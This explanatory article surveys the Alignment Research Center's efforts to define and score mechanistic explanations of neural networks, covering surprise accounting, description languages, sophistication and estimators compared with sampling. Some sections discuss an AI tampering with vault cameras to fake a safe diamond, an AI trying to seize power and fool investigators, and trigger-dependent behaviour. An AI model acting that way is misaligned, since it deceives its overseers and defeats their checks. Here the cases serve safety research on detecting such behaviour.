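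Hilton eventually agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of explanations for alignment can avoid empirical regularities, because realistic models learn from real data. Another reader suggested making the problem formal, with one network generating the inputs and a second judging whether the outputs are catastrophic. However, the generating network would also have learned from real data, and someone would have to explain its behaviour. Hilton still preferred to first work out what an explanation is, though he saw some value in pursuing both questions in parallel.

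### Explaining all of the computation

The fullest reply, from 2026, is almost certainly by Paul Christiano. Its author mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano's *Returning to ARC* separates "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" in nearly the same words as the reply.

Christiano concedes that ARC's 2025 plan had the weakness Matolcsi described. Under that plan, ARC expected to accept some logical facts as brute, meaning without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need one. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining, and it accepts brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For a given chess program and opponent, an explanation should predict how much losing the queen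 lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games would with the same amount of computing.

ARC also hopes to learn one explanation of the whole network during training and leave unstructured details to an estimator that becomes more accurate with more computing time. The plan no longer selects an explanation to fit each question. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need up to about n further bits of advice. The number of bits needed to state a question depends on the description language, so the same question might justify 10 extra bits of advice in one language and 3 in another.

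Christiano prefers simpler facts about data, without drawing a line between those that need explaining and those that don't. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the network can represent it. The claim that a model M always behaves nicely is about as complicated as M itself. Treating it as a fact about data would mean supposing that the world draws inputs at random and discards those on which M would misbehave, which no sensible learner would believe.

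The Alignment Research Center also argues that data and models should be treated differently because training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Data has not been optimised to fool anyone, unless somebody has tampered with it. Researchers can therefore learn about data by sampling, as long as they don't judge the model by sampling too.

This division can greatly reduce the data we need. Suppose a model fails whenever its input exceeds 3, and its inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We know the standard deviation but not the average. About one input in 740 causes a failure. We could estimate this rate by counting failures in a sample, or we could use the sample to estimate the average and then calculate the rate from it. The second method needs about 1/69 as many inputs for the same precision.

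The saving depends on the bell curve being the right description. Under the bell curve, a model that fails only above 6 has a failure rate of about one in a billion. But if one input in 10,000 comes from some other source and always exceeds 6, the true rate is about 100,000 times higher. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these exceptions. The simplest description of such a sample would then miss the source of nearly all the failures, even if nobody chose the sample to hide it.

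### Simpler in which language

If "simpler" means shorter, applying Christiano's preference requires choosing a language in which to measure length. The choice hardly matters for his main comparison, because the fact about "Obama" takes a few dozen bits to state, while a description of a large network can take trillions.

But the comparison assumes that a hypothesis about the data has to describe M in full. Someone explaining M already has its weights. If the language can refer to "the network in question", then "discard any input on which it misbehaves" takes one line of code and a test for misbehaviour. The preference for simple facts therefore protects us only if facts about the data are not allowed to refer to the network. Christiano's plan to learn these facts by predicting data seems to imply such a rule. The rule is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, where the training data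 depend partly on the model's own actions.

The choice between gravity and two separate facts is much closer, and it can depend on the language. Christiano accepts that some capacity allocation remains, because someone has to decide which facts about the data to include. He wants to include roughly the facts the model has learned, by training a flexible representation until it captures everything needed to predict the model's loss. This is close to the earlier proposal to imitate training. The code lengths then come from the representation and its training procedure, and a different representation could favour different facts.

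ARC's other idea for separating structure from brute fact is sophistication. A string of coin tosses has no short program, even though the only important fact about it is that it's random. Sophistication therefore counts only part of a description. We look for a short program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a random member. The length of that program measures the structure, and the bits needed to pick out the string from the set are brute facts.

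This defines the term, but the program must still be written in some language, and the definition doesn't cover what a model has learned. The Alignment Research Center is interested in versions that limit the program's running time. Such a limit wouldn't exclude gravity, because Newton's law is short and quick to apply. The hard part was finding the law, and neither a program's length nor its running time measures that difficulty.

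Christiano thinks ARC could quickly test its approach to real data once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include handling real data, at about 10 percent. Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero.

### The cheap explanation of a safe diamond

These choices affect whether explanations can help with eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI guards a diamond in a vault that its owners can see only through cameras. The AI could protect the diamond or tamper with the cameras so that they show a diamond that is no longer there. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a three-step plan: define what an explanation is, find explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour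 has the same explanation. If the cameras have always shown a diamond because it was there, and now show one for some other reason, the check should raise an alarm.

Whether the alarm goes off depends on which explanation was chosen during training. Suppose the full explanation, in which the AI keeps thieves out and the cameras record what is in the vault, takes 500 bits and leaves no surprise. In a language with words for goals and competence, a shorter explanation is that a capable AI is making sure the cameras show a diamond. If this takes 30 bits and also leaves no surprise, it is chosen because it is 470 bits shorter. It remains true when the AI has tampered with the cameras, so the check finds nothing new and no alarm goes off.

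Matolcsi calls explanations of this kind teleological, meaning that they appeal to a purpose. He doesn't think a language can ban them. For example, people expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, and there is no other short way to explain that expectation. But he never learned how ARC would decide how much of an explanation may be teleological.

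The 2026 position rules out the short explanation for the AI itself, because the AI's goals and competence result from a computation and an explanation has to derive them from the weights. It still allows the short explanation for people or machines outside the model. If the AI hires someone or builds another AI to guard the vault, an explanation may again treat "the new guard does its job" as a simple fact about the world. Christiano agrees that the owners would then be unsure whether the new AI is aligned, and says the first AI would be unsure too.

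Even with a complete explanation of the computation, people can get answers only to questions they can state. Christiano expects that an explanation of a chess program would never include a statement that the program isn't trying, but that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it isn't. To detect an AI's attempt to seize power, he would estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This estimate should rise sharply once an attempt begins, unless the AI could also fool the investigators. He therefore suggests asking about an investigation at the most revealing moment after people have shut down every AI, though he considers even this far from foolproof.

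In the vault example, "the diamond is still there" is hard to state formally, unlike "the cameras show a diamond". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped to avoid this problem by detecting when a good result happens for the wrong reasons. By June 2026 that work was mostly on hold, and the ARC researcher who described the agenda did not think anyone there could explain in detail how it would work.

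## Ways to tie the score to something outside the language

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has several standards that compare an explanation with something like the amount of selection in training or the accuracy of random sampling, rather than with a rival explanation. If one of these standards gave the same result in every reasonable description language, researchers could use it without first agreeing on a language.

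### Bits of optimization

In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center counts a network as fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. We can calculate those bits as log2(1/p), where p is the share of untrained networks that would do as well as the trained one. If one untrained network in 1,024 would do as well, training supplied 10 bits.

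This count doesn't involve the explanation, so translating the explanation into another language doesn't change it. But the count requires a probability distribution over untrained networks, which *AlgZoo* doesn't specify. The obvious candidate is the initialization, the distribution programmers draw a network's weights from before training. For example, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw each weight from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer.

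We can calculate the share for ARC's ten-weight network. A network of this shape matches the trained network's error rate of 1 in 13,000 as long as the weaker facts that brought ARC's total down to 29.8 bits are true of it. With two neurons, the 2/n rule gives every weight a standard deviation of 1. Integrating over the ten weights then gives a share of about one in 1.3 billion, or 30 bits of optimization.

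Other initializations give very different answers. If the recurrent weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same calculation gives 37 bits. PyTorch's default for recurrent networks draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n for n neurons, or between −0.71 and 0.71 for two. In an accurate network, both weights between the neurons must be at least 1 after standardizing, so their product must also be at least 1. Standardizing doesn't change the product, and under PyTorch's default it can't exceed 0.5. No untrained network would therefore do as well, and the number of bits is infinite.

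ARC's total of 40 bits for this network is 10 bits above the first figure and 3 above the second, although a proper comparison would also have to use the initialization to count the bits for the explanation's facts. ARC also says that the number of bits in the weights is an upper bound on the bits of optimization. Ten 32-bit weights have 2³²⁰ possible settings, and the bound holds if all of them are equally likely. It fails for PyTorch's default initialization, which gives the trained weights zero probability.

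When we use one distribution for everything, the standard is also very strict. Write B for the behaviour and E for the explanation. The probability of both is P(B) × P(E given B), so

total surprise = bits of optimization + log2(1/P(E given B))

The last term is zero only if the explanation is true of every network that performs equally well. For Hilton's 23-bit circuit, 4.3 bits come from optimization, because 4.9 percent of random circuits always output TRUE. The other 18.7 bits arise because only about one in 413,000 of the circuits that always output TRUE has the full De Morgan pattern. By this count, Hilton's explanation is far from a full understanding.

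In the Alignment Research Center's 2024 post, Hilton reached a near match by counting the 24 choices that his design fixed. If he had instead drawn circuits at random until one always output TRUE, he would have needed about 20 draws and could have ended up with the same circuit, but its bits of optimization would be 4.3 instead of 24. We therefore need to know how a system was selected, as well as which systems it was selected from.

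Even if researchers agree on the count, they can use the standard only to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, not to choose between two equally good ones. If two explanations are each true of half the networks that perform as well as the one being explained, both score 1 bit above the standard. A bare restatement of the behaviour meets the standard exactly, because it is true of all those networks.

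### Slack in the length of an explanation

Instead of asking for an exact number of bits, we could require only that an explanation be short compared with the system it explains. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture does this for reversible circuits with the coincidence described earlier, that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier, a program that reads a circuit and a string of advice and either accepts or rejects them, with these properties:

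- It runs in polynomial time.
- For every circuit with the coincidence, it accepts some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, it accepts no advice at all.

The verifier's accepted strings are in effect a description language. Since the conjecture is only that a suitable verifier exists, nobody has to choose the language in advance. In a reply to readers, Hilton notes that the conjecture doesn't specify a proof system either. If the conjecture required the verifier to reject every circuit without the coincidence, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Allowing mistakes on 1 percent of random circuits makes it much weaker.

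ARC gives an example in which the verifier has to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit passes its first n inputs through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. It then has only 2ⁿ chances to break the coincidence, each with probability 2^(−n), so the coincidence holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. The verifier must accept all such circuits that have the coincidence, and it can't tell them from the 63 percent that don't. Measured in bits, pointing out the unchanged inputs is still a very good explanation, since with n = 10 it reduces the leftover surprise from about 1,477 bits to 1.4.

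ARC's matching sampling principle makes a similar claim about networks. Let θ be a network's weights and |θ| their total length. According to the Alignment Research Center, every architecture has an estimator, a fixed program that predicts the network's average output from θ and some advice. For every θ there is advice of length O(|θ|), which means at most some constant times |θ|. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator must then meet three requirements:

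- It takes no longer than a constant times the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what random sampling achieves on average with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator gets roughly as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a typical error may be no larger than half a percentage point.

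ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of the advice. It wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, so the advice can't be much larger than the network. It also argues that any object's structure has a compact description, because an object with far more structure than its size would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

The two claims tolerate many changes of language. The parity function provides a test, because its description length depends so heavily on the permitted gates:

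| Change of language | Effect on description length | Still proportional to the original length? | Still polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal language to another | Adds at most a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Sixteen kinds of gate to AND, OR and NOT | n − 1 gates become 3(n − 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Sixteen kinds of gate to AND, OR and NOT, without reusing outputs | n − 1 gates become n² − 1 | No | Yes |
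| Sixteen kinds of gate to an OR of ANDs | n − 1 gates become 2^(n−1) cases | No | No |

The first row is the invariance theorem. A limit of O(|θ|) is even looser than the theorem's, since a language could make every explanation ten times longer and stay within the limit. The estimator is chosen first and has to work for every θ, which also prevents some rigging, because giving one favourite network a short name doesn't help.

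For the same reason, neither claim can rank two explanations of one network. Suppose a 16-million-bit network has one explanation of 10 million bits and another of 20 million. Both are short enough if the constant is 2, but only the shorter one is if the constant is 1, and neither claim specifies the constant. For a single network, the limit rules out no explanation, because every finite length is at most some constant times |θ|. The no-coincidence conjecture is even less suited to ranking, since its verifier can only accept or reject.

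### What "mechanistic" excludes

The matching sampling principle would be trivial without its third requirement, that the estimator be "mechanistic". An estimator could meet the other two requirements by ignoring the advice and taking random samples. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

In one of ARC's examples, a simple argument suggests that a network with n binary inputs outputs 0 on average, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural fact connecting those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, the advice has to include the reason.

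In another of ARC's examples, the advice supplies part of the explanation and the estimator computes the rest. A circuit has 100 binary inputs and outputs 1 about 49 percent of the time, while a naive argument predicts 50 percent. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. Suppose that only ten of the inputs matter, and that the circuit outputs 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should state that only those ten matter, which takes about 44 bits if every set of ten is equally likely. It should not state the figure of 502, which has no structural reason. The estimator finds that figure by checking all 1,024 cases.

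If the estimator has time for only 512 checks, it can guess that half of the remaining cases output 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects that structure will often help only modestly, so the general principle aims to match sampling instead of beating it.

In surprise accounting, each successful check could add a bit, or the checks could be free once the ten inputs are known. The matching sampling principle avoids that choice by giving the estimator a fixed amount of computing time. But that limit does not determine which inferences from the 44-bit statement count as mechanistic, so someone still has to decide which steps of reasoning are free.

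### Random questions

A simpler way to defeat the principle as stated so far is for the advice to give the network's average output as a number, which the estimator then copies. Twenty bits would be enough for an accuracy of about one part in a million.

In the Alignment Research Center's remedy, the network now takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The context is drawn at random only after the advice is fixed, so the advice can't be tailored to it. The estimator must predict the network's average output over x for that c, and its squared error, averaged over all contexts, must be no larger than that of sampling.

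This works only if there are too many contexts to list in the advice. Suppose a network has a million weights and its advice can be up to 10 million bits long. If c has 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and a table with a 20-bit answer for each takes 20,480 bits, which easily fits. If c has 40 bits, the table would take about 22 trillion bits. Ten million bits could then hold the answers for fewer than one context in two million, so the advice has to contain something that helps with the rest.

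ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because the context might be a program that the network runs. The advice can't depend on the context, so the estimator would have to predict the average output of the worst possible program without advice specific to it.

Random questions remove the benefit of a language with a short name for one particular answer. They also make it pointless to pick one argument from a billion because it happens to give the right number, since the same argument would probably be wrong in the next context. But the result now depends on how the contexts are distributed. Consider two explanations of a model that behaves differently when a trigger is present:

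| | Error with the trigger | Error without it | Average squared error, trigger in 1% of contexts | Average squared error, trigger in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that misses the trigger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| Explanation that includes the trigger | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.005 |

Which explanation is better depends on the share of contexts that contain the trigger. Under ARC's principle, every string of bits for c is equally likely, which formally determines that share. But whoever designs the architecture decides what those bits mean, and so how often the trigger appears. Christiano and colleagues gave up on averaging over similar problems partly for this reason.

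The advice may also contain claims that the estimator can't check. ARC considers a family of networks that behave like unrelated random functions, from which someone has picked the one with the most unusual average output. No structure explains that average, so the advice can only be a claim that the network was chosen for being unusual. ARC accepts such claims because verifying them would take the estimator about |θ| times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

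### Advice as compression

The standards so far say how good advice must be but not what it looks like. ARC's most concrete idea is that advice could be a compressed version of the network. The Alignment Research Center calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. Its plan has two steps:

- Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every network that is not efficiently compressible.
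- For any other network, let the advice be an efficient compression. The estimator checks that the compression rebuilds the network and then applies the method from the first step to the compression.

The idea is that structure which would mislead an estimator also makes a network easier to describe. Once we remove that structure, what remains should behave like a random network, so a method that works for random networks should be accurate on it.

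Hilton's circuit takes 45 bits to specify in full but only 22 with the De Morgan pattern, and the 23 bits saved equal the surprise of the explanation. In general, a pattern with probability 2^(−k) in the reference class can save about k bits, minus the length of the program that fills in the pattern.

That program's length depends on the language. Suppose it takes 300 bits in one language and 1,000 in another. For a circuit of the same design with N inputs, where N is a power of 2, the pattern saves 3N − 1 bits. Such a circuit is then compressible in the first language if it has at least 128 inputs, but in the second only if it has at least 512. The same 256-input circuit would therefore need advice in the first language but count as unstructured in the second.

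ARC shows that a single language would be enough in principle. Advice for a network rewritten as a program for a universal machine also works for the original network, so a good estimator for one such machine, with a limit of a million steps, would cover every architecture within that limit. Rewriting adds a constant number of bits, which doesn't matter when the length limit is O(|θ|), but in the circuit example a constant of 700 bits changed whether a circuit was compressible.

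Hilton has since said that the compression plan doesn't work quite as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights and then uses only the result. Someone could have searched for weights that make the result all zeros. The result is then very simple and matters a great deal for the network's behaviour, but there may be no efficient way to compress the weights, because rebuilding them from the zeros would require reversing the function. The advice should then compress the result instead. An explainer therefore has to choose which of a network's intermediate quantities to describe, much as with features.

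Hilton also describes advice as a structured distribution over weights, under which the trained weights look like a random draw. This reference class is made to fit one network, so choosing it after seeing the weights is a flaw unless the bits needed to specify the distribution count towards the advice.

### Time limits and sophistication

A short description of a network can be useless if it takes too long to run. For example, rebuilding AlphaZero from a short program and a random seed means repeating its training. In 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center suggested that advice might be a sequence of programs, each longer and faster than the last, and that each program might be a time-bounded version of sophistication.

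To define sophistication precisely, take a set S that contains the string x, and let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists S. Picking x out of the set takes another log2|S| bits, where |S| is the number of its members. The set qualifies if

K(S) + log2|S| ≤ K(x) + s

where s is a small allowance. This means that describing x by way of S takes hardly more bits than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among the sets that qualify.

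Both K(S) and K(x) depend on the universal machine. As in the invariance theorem, let c and d be the lengths of the two interpreters. If a set qualifies on one machine with an allowance of s, it is guaranteed to qualify on the other only if the allowance there is raised to s + c + d. If we keep s fixed, a small change in K(S) or K(x) can therefore cause a huge change in sophistication.

Suppose that the allowance is 50 bits and that x has two candidate sets. The first takes 100 bits to specify, but describing x through it takes 60 bits more than K(x). The second takes a million bits to specify, and describing x through it takes exactly K(x) bits. Only the second qualifies, so the sophistication of x is a million bits. If a change of machine reduces the first set's excess from 60 bits to 40, that set also qualifies, and the sophistication falls to about 100 bits. The theorem guarantees that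 K(x) changes by at most a constant, but this guarantee doesn't extend to sophistication with a fixed allowance.

A time limit makes the score depend on the choice of machine in another way. One universal machine may need many times as many steps as another to run the same program. If a program takes 10 million steps on one machine and 30 million on another, a limit of 20 million steps admits it only on the first. On the second, the shortest program that is fast enough could be far longer. Winer's sequence would reduce this problem because it covers many time limits, so changing the machine would move a program along the sequence instead of excluding it.

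It must also be possible to find the advice. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that it reveals nothing except its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no feasible analysis of the finished network would reveal its structure. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm sees the random choices made in training and produces the advice in about the time training takes.

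That version ties the explanation to the training run more closely than any count of bits does. But it still needs a format for the advice, and according to Winer, ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial example in which such advice makes an estimator work.

### Error against compute

Researchers can avoid counting an explanation's bits by scoring only the estimate it produces. They plot the estimate's mean squared error against the amount of computation used, and compare the curve with the one for random sampling. An explanation in another language gets the same score if it leads to the same estimate with the same amount of computation.

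Wu and colleagues used this test for networks with random weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are its averages, its variances and correlations, and similar statistics for three or more neurons at once. The most detailed version in the experiments tracked groups of up to four neurons.

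For a fixed number of layers, reaching a squared error of around ε² by sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width of the network. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to only n/ε², so it gains by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and values of ε² that shrink at least as fast as 1/n². In the experiments they used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer:

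| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks groups of four neurons |

The method did especially well on rare events. For four-layer networks, with about as much computing as 5,695 samples require, its relative error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. That many samples would usually include no such event.

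These results are strong evidence that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling, but they don't test any language for advice, because the method receives only the weights and an error tolerance. For random networks, the statistics for small groups of neurons matter most, so the method can track those first without advice about which ones are important. In a trained network, Hilton expects particular statistics for larger groups to matter much more, and he suspects that advice will have to specify them.

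Naming the groups makes the description longer again. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million groups of four, so naming one takes 27 bits and naming a thousand takes about 27,000. A language with a short term for some regular family of groups could name all the groups in that family in far fewer bits. Random networks can't show which families such a language should include.

Whether the method beats sampling also depends on how we measure computation. Wu and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic. Hilton says the method often loses to sampling when measured by running time, because nobody has seriously optimized the code. Wu and colleagues expect better code to remove this disagreement between the two measures.

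ARC has since run a public contest on the same problem with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Entrants submitted programs that estimate the average activations of random networks using a limited number of operations. AIcrowd says ARC's published methods break down as networks get deeper, and producing such methods for trained networks is "remarkably hard". In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. So the organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

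The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, also had stricter rules on counting. Entrants could no longer use compiled code, parallel threads or outside numerical libraries, because the contest's meter would miss some of the computation. They could still include weights and lookup tables as data files. Those files are the closest thing in the contest to advice, but entrants had to prepare them before seeing the test networks, so the files couldn't describe the structure of any particular test network.

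One test uses a trained network, the 432-weight network from *AlgZoo*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenges researchers to estimate its accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than sampling would give for the same amount of compute. The true accuracy is 95.3 percent, and 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of it. Because anyone could write a program that outputs 95.3 percent, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy and averaging the method's error over many noisy copies. Using networks trained from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute.

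*AlgZoo* presented this as an unsolved problem in January 2026, and a later paper by Wu and colleagues still lists trained networks as a key open challenge. They think a method for such networks will probably need access to the training run to find the relevant structure. ARC says it is "less focused" on surprise accounting than on matching sampling, which is easier to work with and more relevant to predicting rare failures.
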